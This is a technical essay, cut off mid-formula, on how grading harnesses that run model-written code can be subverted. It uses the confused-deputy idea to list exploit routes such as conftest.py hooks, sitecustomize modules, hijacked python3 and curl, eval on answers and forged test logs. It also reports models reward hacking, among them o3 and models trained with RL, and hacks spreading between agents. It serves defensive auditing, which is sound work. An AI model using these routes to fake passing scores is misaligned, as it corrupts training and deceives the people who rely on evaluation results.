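# Ambient Authority and Confused Deputies in Grading Harnesses That Run Policy-Written Code

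## How a grader that runs submitted code becomes a confused deputy

A grading harness, or grader, is software that checks a language model's work on a task and reports a score. For a programming task, the checks usually include running code that the model wrote, since reading a program is a poor way to find out whether it works. If the account that runs this code has permission to write the score, the code can write it too, and the model can earn full marks for a task it never did. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

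Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The policy is the model being trained or evaluated, so called because it chooses the actions. The submission is everything the policy leaves behind that reaches the grader, including files nobody asked for. The verdict is the pass, fail or number that the grader returns. The rest of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where this fault has been called the confused deputy since 1988.

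### One task from instruction to reward

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* is a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks in five programming languages. In one task, abs-stepped-slices, the policy must add Python-style steps to slices in ABS, a small scripting language with an interpreter written in Go. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` should return every second character, giving "ace".

The task's files follow the format of Harbor, a framework for running models on such tasks. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. The environment is normally a container, a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the host's operating-system kernel. The policy edits the interpreter in this container, tries it on expressions of its own and commits the result. DeepSWE then extracts the commits as a patch and applies the patch in a second,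 clean container, where the tests run. A setup that grades in a different environment from the one the policy worked in is called a separate verifier. The handoff is the declared set of files that may cross from one environment to the other, which here is the patch.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of one of the task's 12 tests, a Go function that begins with a list of inputs and their expected results, such as "ace" for a step of 2, "fedcba" for a step of −1 and an error message for a step of 0. For each input, the function calls the interpreter, checks the type of the result and compares its value with the expected one. The 12 tests cover 109 inputs. Go compiles a test and the code it tests into a single program, so the expected values, such as "ace", are in the same process as the interpreter that the policy has just rewritten.

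The grader then has to turn the test run into a number. Harbor's *Task Structure* gives a sample script for a common case. The script runs pytest, a Python test runner, and checks the exit code, the integer a program returns when it ends. It writes 1 to a reward file if the code is zero and 0 otherwise. DeepSWE's verifier writes a file with both a pass-or-fail reward and the fraction of tests that passed.

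In training, that number changes the model. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes how the company's training library runs the task's test script once after each attempt and passes the result to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. The guide's example uses groups of eight. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and the eighth fakes a pass. The group's mean reward is 1/8, so the fake scores 7/8 above the mean and each honest failure scores 1/8 below it. The update makes whatever the eighth attempt did more likely, whether or not anyone looks at the code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two safeguards against this in the training of a recent model. The developers graded each patch in a separate environment, and a second model examined passing submissions and gave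 zero reward to those it classed as successful hacks.

A benchmark only adds up the grader's verdicts, so each false pass does less damage than it would in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports DeepSWE results as the share of scored attempts that pass, with each model running the full suite four times. If all 452 attempts are scored, each false pass adds about 0.2 percentage points to the score. But a trick that works on one task often works on every task with the same test script.

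### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they changed the compiler to record them in a file, (SYSX)STAT, whose name they built into the program. An ordinary user's compilation had no right to write in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory. That directory, SYSX, also held the company's billing information, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and entered it as the destination for debugging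 output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file for writing because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found none of them adequate. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse names in SYSX either, since some people had legitimate access there, and the debugging code was written before the name SYSX existed. A special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong only later, when somebody gave the whole program a license to support a different feature.

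The diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from both its license and the user who invoked it. Authority here means the effects a program can cause, such as writing a given file or opening a connection. The user's authority covered that user's files. The compiler needed the license to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but it could not specify which one it was relying on when it asked to open a file. The operating system allowed the request if either was sufficient.

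In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) supplied the standard term, ambient authority, for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix call that opens a file. The program gives a name but presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. They define a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into wielding its authority inappropriately. A deputy can be confused in this sense without having a bug in the usual sense, and Hardy's compiler arguably had none.

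Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using. But some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and permit its use. The compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file and use it only for statistics. The user would supply another for the destination of the debugging output. A user who had no right to write the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, and so could not make the compiler overwrite it by typing its name.

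### The grader's authority and the policy's choices

A grader stands roughly where the compiler stood.

| | Tymshare's compiler | A grader |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of its own | Writing any file in SYSX | Writing the reward, reading the expected answers, controlling the test process |
| Why it has it | To record statistics | To report whether the task is done |
| What the less privileged party supplies | The name of a debugging file | Source code, other files in the submission, printed output |
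| The misuse | Debugging output replaces the bills | An unsolved task gets a pass |

The grader's most direct power is the ability to write the reward. In Harbor's format, the reward file has a fixed, public path, and whatever valid number it contains at the end is the result. Prime Intellect, whose software also runs Harbor tasks, documents that a valid reward file still counts even if the verifier exits with an error. Under that rule, code that can write the file's final value can set the reward regardless of the test results.

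Harbor copies the tests folder into the environment when grading begins. In the ABS task, that folder contains "ace" and the other expected values, so an interpreter that can look them up doesn't need to implement slices. Control of the test process matters because the sample script treats a zero exit code from pytest as the only evidence of success, and submitted code runs inside pytest once a test imports it.

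*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can keep building on their own code, protects the same resources. Its verifiers build and run the policy's code as an unprivileged user that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and they end the policy's processes before computing the reward.

The grader holds these powers, but the policy decides part of the grader's behaviour. The policy writes the functions that the tests call, so it chooses what happens during each call. It also chooses what the program prints, which matters if the grader reads results from a log. It can add files that the test runner looks for by name and loads automatically, of which pytest's configuration files are the best-known example. All of this is legitimate input, because a grader has to accept source code and run it, just as the compiler had to accept a file name.

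The comparison is imperfect because a grader executes the submission, whereas Hardy's compiler only wrote text to a file that a user had named and never ran anything of the user's. Suppose the test script runs as root, the Unix account with full privileges, as it does in Harbor's sample configuration. If the script reads a settings file from the submission and acts on it, the script is a confused deputy in the strict sense, because it is a trusted program misusing its authority on someone else's instructions. But if a test imports the policy's module, the module itself runs as root, without a deputy. This is closer to what Hardy called the companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a person who runs a program gives it all of their authority.

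The distinction matters because the two faults need different fixes. A trusted program that acts on untrusted settings needs a way to specify which authority it is using and for whom, while submitted code that runs as root needs to be run without root privileges. People who write about graders tend to use one name for both faults, which does little harm as long as whoever builds the grader checks for both.

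*Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as all of a system's protection mechanisms, both hardware and software, that enforce its security policy. A grader's trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for its verdict to be sound. In the ABS task, these include the test file, the Go tools, the script that writes the reward and the kernel. They also include the interpreter the policy submitted, because it runs in the same process as the test. The verdict on the submission therefore depends on the submission itself behaving correctly.

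### Why ordinary test runners do not help

Programmers have run tests for decades without worrying about any of this, because they use test runners to find their own mistakes. A developer who makes the test process exit early with a success code still has a broken program. The designers of test runners could therefore assume that the author of the code wants true results, and they favoured convenience. Test runners load tests in the same process as the code, read configuration from the project's own folders and let a project customise how it reports outcomes, all of which is useful in ordinary development.

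The assumption doesn't hold in grading, because the author of the code benefits from a pass whether or not the code solves the task. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) labels the default pytest evaluator "leaky" and treats a pass under it as ambiguous, since the submission may have solved the task or exploited the evaluator. The study calls a pass a confirmed hack only if a detector finds a known trick in the code and the submission fails under a stricter evaluator. Either sign alone could mislead, because the suspicious code might never run and the stricter evaluator might reject honest work for unrelated reasons.

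When a test run crashes halfway, a developer investigates, but an automated grader has to decide by rule. The safe rule is to fail closed, which means treating a crash, a timeout or a malformed result as a failure. *Multi-step SWE* gives zero reward if the build fails, if grading runs out of time or if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares. The last condition prevents a submission from passing by stopping the tests it would fail.

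Programming contests, where a machine scores programs submitted by people, are a precedent. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) starts from the premise that contest graders must run potentially malicious code, and surveys the attacks on them. Contest organisers have an easier job in one respect. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the contest literature assumes a submission is a single program for the grader to compile and run, whereas a coding model submits a modified environment, which has many more places to put something unexpected.

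### Two meanings of "capability"

Linux has a feature called capabilities, which differs from the capabilities proposed as a cure for confused deputies. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, Linux has since version 2.2 divided the traditional powers of root into separate units, called capabilities, which an administrator can switch on or off for each thread. Miller and colleagues give the example of CAP_CHOWN, the power to change the ownership of any file on the system. These capabilities are flags from a fixed list, and none refers to an individual file. A thread also doesn't present its flags when it makes a request, so by the definition above they are still ambient authority, divided into smaller units.

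Running a grading container "with all capabilities dropped" is a sensible precaution that removes the special powers of root. But a process without those capabilities can still write to any file its account has permission to write, so the precaution doesn't protect the reward file if the account can write to it.

The nearest thing to Hardy's capabilities on an ordinary Linux machine is the file descriptor, the handle that a process receives when it opens a file. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, uses one to fix a simplified version of the compiler story. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler, which never handles a file name. A process can get a descriptor only by opening the file, inheriting the descriptor or receiving it from another process, so it cannot get one by guessing its number. Miller and colleagues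 consider descriptors nearly but not fully equivalent to object capabilities, because the channel for passing them between processes still depends on ordinary file permissions. From here on, "capability" alone means an object capability, which is an unforgeable reference.

Miller and colleagues claim only that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable, since a careless program can still use the right permission for the wrong purpose. A container, by contrast, keeps the submission away from the host and other people's files, but in the ABS task it leaves the policy's interpreter in the same process as the answer "ace". Would explicit grants that give each piece of code only the authority its task needs stop the exploits that the container does not?

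## Listing the routes by which submitted files gain the grader's authority

To find where submitted files gain the grader's authority, a harness author first has to list everything the grader loads, runs, parses or accepts as true that the policy could have written. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest asking of every input a scorer reads, "what if the agent controlled this?" Their automated auditor, BenchJack, built working exploits for all ten benchmarks it examined, and most of the cases below come from that audit.

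*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) represents the inventory as a graph. The nodes are files and programs, and the edges are the operations one can perform on another. Each resource belongs to the policy, the grader or both. An analysis marks whatever the policy controls and follows the mark along the edges, from setup through testing to reward collection. If the mark reaches the tests or the score by a path the task does not allow, that path is a route for an exploit. Executable content stays marked after it crosses the declared handoff, because a file that is allowed to cross can still do harm.

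A harness author can make a rough version of this graph by hand with strace, a Linux tool that records system calls. It shows every file the grader opens and every program it starts while grading an honest solution. Any path on that list that the policy could have written needs an explanation. Failed lookups matter too, because the policy can add a file that the grader looks for and does not find.

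### Test configuration loaded by convention

pytest treats any file called `conftest.py` as part of the test suite. Developers use these files for shared set-up, and no test has to import them. At start-up pytest loads the ones beside the requested tests and in the folders above, and it loads others as it reaches their folders. The code runs inside the test process with the test account's privileges. It can register hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points, and one of those points comes just as pytest draws up the report on a test.

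pytest also reads a settings file, which may be `pytest.ini`, `pyproject.toml`, `tox.ini` or `setup.cfg`, and which it finds by searching upwards from the tests. The settings can add command-line options, load plugins and extend the list of folders from which Python imports modules. An installed package can declare itself a plugin as well, and pytest then loads it even if nothing in the project mentions it.

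The best-known case concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Its harness applies the policy's patch in a container and runs the repository's tests there. It restores the files listed in the official test patch, so the policy gains nothing by editing them. But a new `conftest.py` at the top of the repository is not on that list, so it stays in place. Wang and colleagues show that nine lines in this file are enough to make every test report a pass. The file's hook changes each result after the test has run, so the harness receives false reports even though the tests themselves are correct.

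Deleting that one file does not close the route. In SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with longer tasks, a patch to the harness removed any `conftest.py` from the top folder, but BenchJack then put one in a subfolder, where pytest still found it. Other languages have their own conventions for loading and running code. In Go, `go test` compiles every `*_test.go` file in a package and runs the package's `init` functions before any test starts. BenchJack's exploit for the Go tasks in SWE-bench Pro added a test file whose `init` function overwrote the program that parses the test results.

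Honest attempts can also affect the verdict through the same conventions. Houlamy and colleagues compared the verdicts of two benchmarks' original graders with those of their own framework, SplitBench, on the same files. The verdicts differed in 18 cases. In 12 of them, the agent had changed test files to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile, and the original grader ran whatever test files it found.

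Pytest's `--trace-config` option lists the active plugins and the `conftest.py` files that pytest has loaded. The header of an ordinary run shows which settings file pytest chose. The harness author can check each of these against the files that the harness restores, at every folder depth.

### Build and install scripts

Many submissions need building before anyone can test them, and build tools run the project's own code by design:

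- When pip installs a Python project from source, it looks in `pyproject.toml` for the build backend, the package that does the building. The backend can live inside the project itself. With setuptools, the most common backend, an existing `setup.py` runs as an ordinary program.
- GNU Make looks for `GNUmakefile`, then `makefile`, then `Makefile`, and uses the first it finds. A submission can therefore displace the original `Makefile` without touching it. A dry run is not a safe way to inspect the result, because Make still runs any shell commands that it needs to work out the values of variables.
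- `npm install` runs the project's `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts, and `npm test` runs whatever command `package.json` lists under that name.
- If a Rust package has a file called `build.rs` in its root, Cargo compiles and runs it before compiling the package. The package's manifest can name another file for the same purpose.

Submitted build scripts run before the first test, with the privileges of the account that runs the build. If the same account later runs the tests, a build script can change the test files, the test runner and the settings before they are used. An installer that reads a submitted dependency list will also fetch the listed packages and may run their install scripts, so code that the submission only names can run too.

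None of BenchJack's ten exploits starts from a build script, probably because easier routes were available. Zheng and colleagues found the nearest documented case, a submission in the Lean proof language that switched off a check the grader's clean rebuild depended on. Houlamy and colleagues mention a cruder attack from programming contests, in which compiling the submission produces enormous output.

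You can find this route mostly by reading. The first step is to list every build and install command that runs after the policy has finished, including any in a container recipe that copies the submission in. The second is to find the manifest or script each command reads and check whether that file comes from the submission or from a trusted copy.

### Imports and start-up files

Python looks for a module in a list of folders and takes the first match. The list normally starts with the script's folder, or with the current folder for a program started with `python -m`, followed later by the standard library and installed packages. pytest also puts a folder near each test file at the front of the list. A file in the repository with the same name as a standard module can therefore take that module's place, unless Python has already loaded the real one.

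When a program imports any module from a package, Python first runs the package's initialiser, `__init__.py`, and that of every package that encloses it. A test that imports one small function therefore runs a lot of code that it never refers to.

A patch to SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, closed the `conftest.py` route. The patched harness rejected any submission that changed any file on a list, which included `conftest.py` and the pytest settings files. BenchJack got around this by putting its code in an ordinary module and adding a line to the package's `__init__.py` that imported it. When the tests imported the package, the code wrote a passing line into the log for each expected test, then ended the process before any real test could run. A harness author can't simply ban changes to `__init__.py`, because legitimate patches may need to edit it.

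Start-up files have a wider reach because they affect every Python program in the environment, including any script that computes the reward. Whenever Python starts, it tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`. It also reads the `.pth` files in the folder of installed packages, and these can contain code for it to execute. Code in either place has the privileges of the program that is starting, so it runs as root whenever root starts Python.

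SkillsBench, which tests how well packaged instructions help models, graded in the container where the policy had worked as root. BenchJack wrote a passing score into the reward file there and protected it with a `sitecustomize` module. The module replaced Python's functions for writing files, so any true score the grader's Python code later wrote would go to a decoy file. Python's isolated mode (`-I`) does not close this route, because it ignores the current folder and Python's environment variables but still loads a `sitecustomize` module from the installed packages. The `-S` option prevents that loading.

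System-call traces are less useful here because Python often reads a folder's listing once and then searches that listing, so a missing module may leave no failed lookup in the trace. Running the grader's programs with `python -v` prints the location of each module as it loads. Any module loaded from a folder the policy could write to belongs in the inventory.

### Executables found by name

When a script runs `python3` without giving a path, the shell searches the directories in `PATH` and runs the first program with that name. A script that starts with `#!/usr/bin/env python3` depends on the same search. The program found this way runs with the caller's privileges.

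FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 very long programming tasks, runs the policy and then the verifier in the same sandbox and under the same user account. The verifier finishes by calling `python3` on a script that computes the reward. Wang and colleagues describe an exploit that installed a program named `python3` in a folder that the system searches before the one containing the real `python3`. When the verifier tried to run the reward script, this program ran instead, wrote the highest score, and returned success.

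A full path would have defeated that trick, but not the one on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. There the grading script uses curl, a standard download tool, to install software needed for the tests. Before finishing, the policy replaces curl in its normal folder. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the test setup later calls the replaced tool, which installs a modified test runner that reports success whether or not the policy solved the task. The policy does nothing during grading, when the grader runs the altered file as root.

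An executable can also change between two tests. Terminal-Bench's polyglot-c-py task requires a single program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the Python side first, then the compiled C side, in the same environment. Houlamy and colleagues found that the Python side could replace the compiled file with one that prints the expected answer. Checking the executables when grading starts would miss this replacement.

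`docker diff` lists the files that have changed in a container since it was created from its image. Every program or shared library on that list is a candidate if the grader might run or load it. The strace record shows which of the listed programs the grader ran, because it gives the full path of every program the grader started, directly or through other programs.

### Git configuration and hooks

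Git runs programs from two places in a repository's `.git` folder. Hooks are scripts that run at set events, such as a commit or a checkout. The configuration file can name other programs, such as one that reports which files have changed, which Git may run even during a routine command like `git status`. All of these programs run as the account that called Git.

Patches and clones do not include the repository's hooks or configuration, so this route exists only if the grader runs Git inside the folder where the policy worked, usually to collect the policy's changes. Git refuses to work in a repository owned by another account, but this check does not help when the policy and the grader both run as root.

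Git ignore rules and configuration can mislead a grader even if no code runs. Ignore rules can leave new files out of the collected changes, and the configuration can make Git show an inaccurate diff between two versions of a file. A reviewer or a model grading the patch would then judge different code from what the tests use.

The material available here documents precautions, not attacks. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model grades each attempt inside the policy's own container. The step that collects the changes does not rely on the repository's Git configuration, so hooks and ignore rules cannot hide an edit. The verifier also records signs of tampering, such as configuration that rewrites diffs or a starting commit dated after the container started.

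A reviewer can find the route by searching the grading scripts for calls to Git and noting the folder in which each one runs. `git --no-pager config --list --show-origin` prints every setting and the file it came from. The command includes `--no-pager` because a repository can change the setting for the pager, the program that displays long output.

### Parsers that execute their input

Some functions used to parse data can also run code that the data specifies. Python's `eval` can turn the text of a list into a list, but it runs any expression it receives. Loading a file in pickle, Python's format for saved objects, can call functions that the file names, and some YAML loaders can do much the same. The code runs during parsing, in the grader's process and with all of the grader's authority.

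In the database tasks of AgentBench, a collection of tasks for testing models as agents, the policy submits its final answer through a tool call whose declared format is a list of strings. The grader did not enforce this format, and it passed any single string that began and ended with square brackets to `eval`. Wang and colleagues submitted an answer that replaced the grader's comparison function with one that always reports a match. That task and every later database task passed.

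The process that ran the answer also had far more authority than it needed. It ran as root in a container into which the developers had mounted the host's Docker socket, the file programs use to control the host's container service. Anyone who can open that socket can start new containers with access to the host's files. The grader only had to compare answers with database query results, so it never needed to start a container. BenchJack's exploit affected only the scores, but the same answer string could have led to control of the host.

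Putting the grader on another machine doesn't remove this route, because the string still reaches the grader. OSWorld, which tests models on desktop software, ran the policy in a virtual machine and the grader on the host. One of its checks asked the virtual machine for a list of favourite applications and passed the reply to `eval`. The policy controlled the virtual machine, so it could run code on the host.

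Restricting what submitted code may call is a weak repair if the code still runs in the grader's process. NetArena, a benchmark on operating computer networks, executed the policy's Python code inside the evaluator. A patch removed the dangerous built-in functions but left a graph library that legitimate solutions require. BenchJack's next submission replaced the library's function for comparing two graphs. The scorer used the same copy of the library, so all its later comparisons succeeded.

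This route is the easiest to search for. In Python, searching for `eval`, `exec`, `pickle.load`, `yaml.load` and `shell=True` finds most cases, and the remaining work is to trace each argument back to its origin. BenchJack includes scanners that do some of this tracing, though its instructions warn that such tools will miss cases.

A parser that executes nothing can still do harm if the grader acts on the result. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own graders allocated memory based on a number in the submission's output, so a very large number could have exhausted the host's memory.

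### Result files and logs

The last route may not require the policy's code to run during grading. The grader reads a file or log and accepts its contents, so the policy only needs to be able to write to that file or log.

FrontierSWE's reward file is the simplest case. Because the policy works in the same sandbox before the verifier starts, it can write a top score into the reward file. If the test script then stops early, perhaps because another file is missing, nothing overwrites the score and Harbor reports it. The replaced `python3` covers attempts in which the script finishes. Several FrontierSWE tasks also skipped some cheating checks if a hidden marker file existed, and the policy could create that file too.

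SWE-bench determines its verdict from the log of the test run, but the program under test can write to the same log and print lines that look exactly like the test runner's. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the harness's developers acknowledge this in their code. The harness catches such lines only when the test command also exits with an error. Terminal-Bench had a related weakness. Its check that all tests had passed returned true for an empty list, so a run with no results counted as a pass.

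General tools cannot settle this for the task author. Harbor's *Reward Kit*, a package for writing verifiers, runs its checks against the policy's workspace and writes the scores to a JSON file. Whether those scores are sound depends on who else can write to that file and what the checks accept as evidence. Heiner and colleagues take the grade from the grading model's own output instead of a file the policy could have changed, and flag any attempt in which a reward file already existed.

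The easiest way to list these routes is to start at the verdict and work backwards. For each value that feeds the verdict, an auditor identifies the file or stream that holds it, every account that can write there, and when the grader clears it. The auditor then tries deleting the file, emptying it, and filling it with nonsense, one at a time, and checks whether the grader still fails closed.

### Three kinds of mistake

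The graders in these cases failed in only three ways. Some relied on a name that the policy controlled, as when Terminal-Bench's script called `curl`. Some ran the policy's code inside their own process, as pytest did with `conftest.py` and AgentBench did with the answer string. Others accepted a report that the policy could write, such as FrontierSWE's reward file.

A single exploit often combines these routes. On Terminal-Bench, the grader looks up curl by name and runs the replacement, then later accepts the report of the test runner that the replacement installed. Zheng and colleagues therefore classify each link of an exploit rather than the whole exploit. This is also a reason to record every link in the inventory, since breaking one may leave the others available to a different exploit.

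AgentBench's mounted Docker socket does not fit any of the three routes. It increased what an intruder could do once inside the grader, but it did not provide a way in. An inventory should therefore note what each process could reach as well as what could reach the process.

### Which of these are confused deputies?

Karp (2025), in *Is this a confused deputy?*, posed a puzzle to cap-talk, a mailing list about capability systems. Alice has a set of files, and Bob runs a service that tells her which of them to update. If Bob is malicious, he names a file outside the set, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. This reverses the roles in Hardy's story, where the caller names a file and the service writes it. A grader is often in Alice's position, because it calls the submission and then acts on what the submission returns.

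People on the list disagreed. Gernot Heiser argued that Alice had in effect trusted Bob with all her data, which made him a "malicious trustee" rather than someone who had confused a deputy. Karp replied that Bob had no permission to write anything and could only name a file. Raoul Duke thought the reversed direction made it a different problem, since a deputy has to be someone other than oneself. Mike Stay saw the same fault in both stories, because in each one party wants some rule to hold and takes names from another who may want to break it.

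Karp's criterion for a confused deputy is that one party names a file and another writes it, so the name arrives separately from the permission. He later suggested the term "rights confusion", because the compiler does not distinguish whose rights it is using. He also observed that someone who has the right to write a file does not need to trick anyone else into writing it.

Together, these remarks give a strict three-part test. A trusted program must act with its own authority, the policy must choose what the program acts on, and the policy must have been unable to do the same thing directly.

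| Case | The grader's mistake | Confused deputy in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted pytest settings that name a log file | Follows a name | Yes, if the policy could not write there itself |
| Git settings that name a program | Follows a name | Yes, if the grader's account has more privileges |
| FrontierSWE's replaced `python3` | Follows a name | No, the policy could already write the reward |
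| Terminal-Bench's replaced curl | Follows a name | No, where the policy was already root |
| SWE-bench's `conftest.py` | Runs policy code in its process | No, a Trojan horse |
| AgentBench's answer string | Runs policy code in its process | Only on a broad definition |
| FrontierSWE's reward file | Accepts a report | No, misplaced trust |
| SWE-bench's test log | Accepts a report | No, misplaced trust |

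The pytest settings create almost exactly the same problem as Hardy's compiler. One setting specifies the file where pytest writes log messages, and pytest opens that file with the authority of the account that runs the tests. If a submitted settings file sets this to a file that only the grader may write to, pytest overwrites it, just as the compiler overwrote the billing file. None of BenchJack's exploits uses this, presumably because a policy that can submit a settings file can usually also submit a `conftest.py`, which is far more powerful.

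The replaced programs look like confused deputies but mostly fail the third part of the test. On FrontierSWE the policy and the verifier ran as the same user, and in most Terminal-Bench tasks the policy was root, so the policy gained no new permissions. It gained the ability to act at the end of grading. It could already write the reward file before grading, but the verifier would normally have overwritten that with the true score. If authority means the effects a program can cause, then the policy obtained the authority to set the final score through the grader, and calling the replaced programs confused deputies is defensible. The situation still differs in practice from Hardy's case, because giving a program a capability to the reward file doesn't protect the score if the policy can rewrite that program.

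AgentBench's answer string meets Miller and colleagues' broader definition of a confused deputy, but not Karp's criterion. The policy supplied a program rather than a file name, so there was no name to pass together with a permission. Stay's first reaction to Karp's puzzle was that it looked like a type error, and that description suits AgentBench better, because the grader expected a list of strings and accepted code. The fix is to parse the string without executing it, although withholding the Docker socket would have limited the damage.

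Heiser's term "malicious trustee" fits the policy in both cases of misplaced trust, but the two cases need different repairs. Only the verifier should write FrontierSWE's reward file, so an access rule can keep the policy out. No such rule can protect SWE-bench's log, because a program under test has to be able to print. Stay made the same point about Alice's files. A capability for each file in the set would stop Bob from naming anything outside it, but he could still name the wrong file within it. Likewise, a submission that prints a false pass writes only to its own output, which it is allowed to do, and the mistake is to treat that output as the test runner's report.

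## Judging whether models will use these routes in training and evaluation

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to look for exploits, but a policy normally has instructions to fix a bug or write a function, and it may never take an open route. How much effort a harness author should spend on closing routes depends on how often models take them unasked and whether the verdict feeds back into training.

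The relevant evidence concerns models that use the grader's authority or its trust in submitted code. Many published figures on cheating instead count models that looked up an answer online or in a leftover file. That problem has different fixes, and a model that often looks up answers may never exploit a grader.

### Early observations

In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported that models from several developers had got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task's set-up (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*). The models had not misunderstood the tasks, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

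OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has used two of the routes described above. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, it replaced Python's timing functions in a speed test so that the benchmark recorded very short running times. In another task, it searched the call stack, the record of currently running functions, found the reference answer that the benchmark had already computed, and returned it as its own. Both tricks worked because the grader kept its timer or the reference answer in the same process as the submission. METR saw reward hacking in about 1–2% of its o3 test cases.

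The rate was far higher on GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing code faster. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* reports that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests, and that o3's rate could reach 30%. Some of these exploits would not count as attacks on a grader, since the tally includes attempts in which models deleted features to fake a speed-up. Even so, the same model's rate evidently varies a great deal with the task.

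Policies cheat more often on tasks they cannot pass honestly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test script and most of the test cases in the working folder, where the agents could edit them. On the 145 sound problems, an agent altered a test file to its own advantage only once. The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. No agent edited the tests there, but the share of attempts that hardcoded the expected answers rose from at most 2.1% to between 22% and 44%. Nine problems is a very small sample, and hardcoding doesn't require the grader's authority. Still, the increase suggests that harness authors should fix broken tests before worrying about the model's own tendency to cheat.

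### One set of submissions under two evaluators

These rates come from models that were not being trained on the grader in question. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by researchers at Meta and Duke University, examines a case where an exploitable grader supplies the reward. The policy returns a main Python file and any number of helper files. The harness writes them all into one folder, and the default evaluator adds a test file and runs pytest there. The researchers track three known ways of fooling this evaluator and audit the results with a strict evaluator that does not use pytest. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function on the same inputs, and compares each returned value with the expected one as normalised text.

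| Exploit | What happens under pytest | What happens under the strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | The process ends with a success code before pytest records a failure | The function returns no value, which counts as a failure |
| Always-equal object | The function returns an object whose equality check is always true, so every comparison succeeds | The object's text does not match the expected answer |
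| `conftest.py` hook | The hook turns failing reports into passes | Nothing loads the file |

The researchers trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard contest problems for 500 steps of GRPO. The reward came from the pytest evaluator and a small format requirement, and the strict evaluator never affected it.

In the first version of the experiment, the system prompt described the three exploits, with wording that ranged from asking the model to use them to forbidding them. In all four models, the pass rate under pytest rose while the pass rate under the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Forbidding the exploits delayed them and made them rarer but did not prevent them.

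The second version is closer to ordinary training. The prompt didn't mention hacking, but the models had been trained on synthetic documents about how test environments work, similar to what a coding model might see in its normal training data. All four still learned to hack. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly used the early exit, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the `conftest.py` hook. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started using the early exit later and used it less often. No model used the always-equal object as its main exploit. A harness author who blocks only the exploit seen in one model's transcripts may therefore miss the one another model uses most.

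The strict evaluator did well, but the Qwen models still got some passes under it, mainly by hardcoding test cases. A separate process cannot prevent that, because a function that returns memorised answers does nothing the evaluator forbids. Also, no model was trained against the strict evaluator. It blocks three exploits its designers had in mind, but the experiment doesn't show what 500 steps of optimisation against it would turn up. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a flaw that could survive in such a design. If the evaluator computes the expected output from the same input object it passed to the submission, the submitted code can change that input to a case it can answer correctly.

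### Spread from one agent to another

The Meta and Duke researchers then used two of the trained models as teammates for models that had never trained on the leaky evaluator. Each new coder saw several of its teammate's passing submissions for other tasks before writing its own code. With ten examples from the model that favoured `conftest.py`, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Examples from the model that favoured early exits had much less effect. With ten of them, no coder's rate of confirmed hacks exceeded 20%. The researchers' explanation is that a `conftest.py` file looks like reusable test infrastructure, whereas a bare exit call looks out of place.

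GPT-5.5's hack rate was near zero, but when its first attempt failed and the evaluator returned the error trace, it went on to produce at least one hack in 24.9% of those episodes, again with ten examples. An evaluation that allows only one attempt would have missed this.

A simple rule describes when hacking grows along a chain of such agents. Let *x* be the share of hacks among the passing submissions that one agent hands to the next. While *x* is small, each handover multiplies it by roughly

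*R* = *kθ* / *u*

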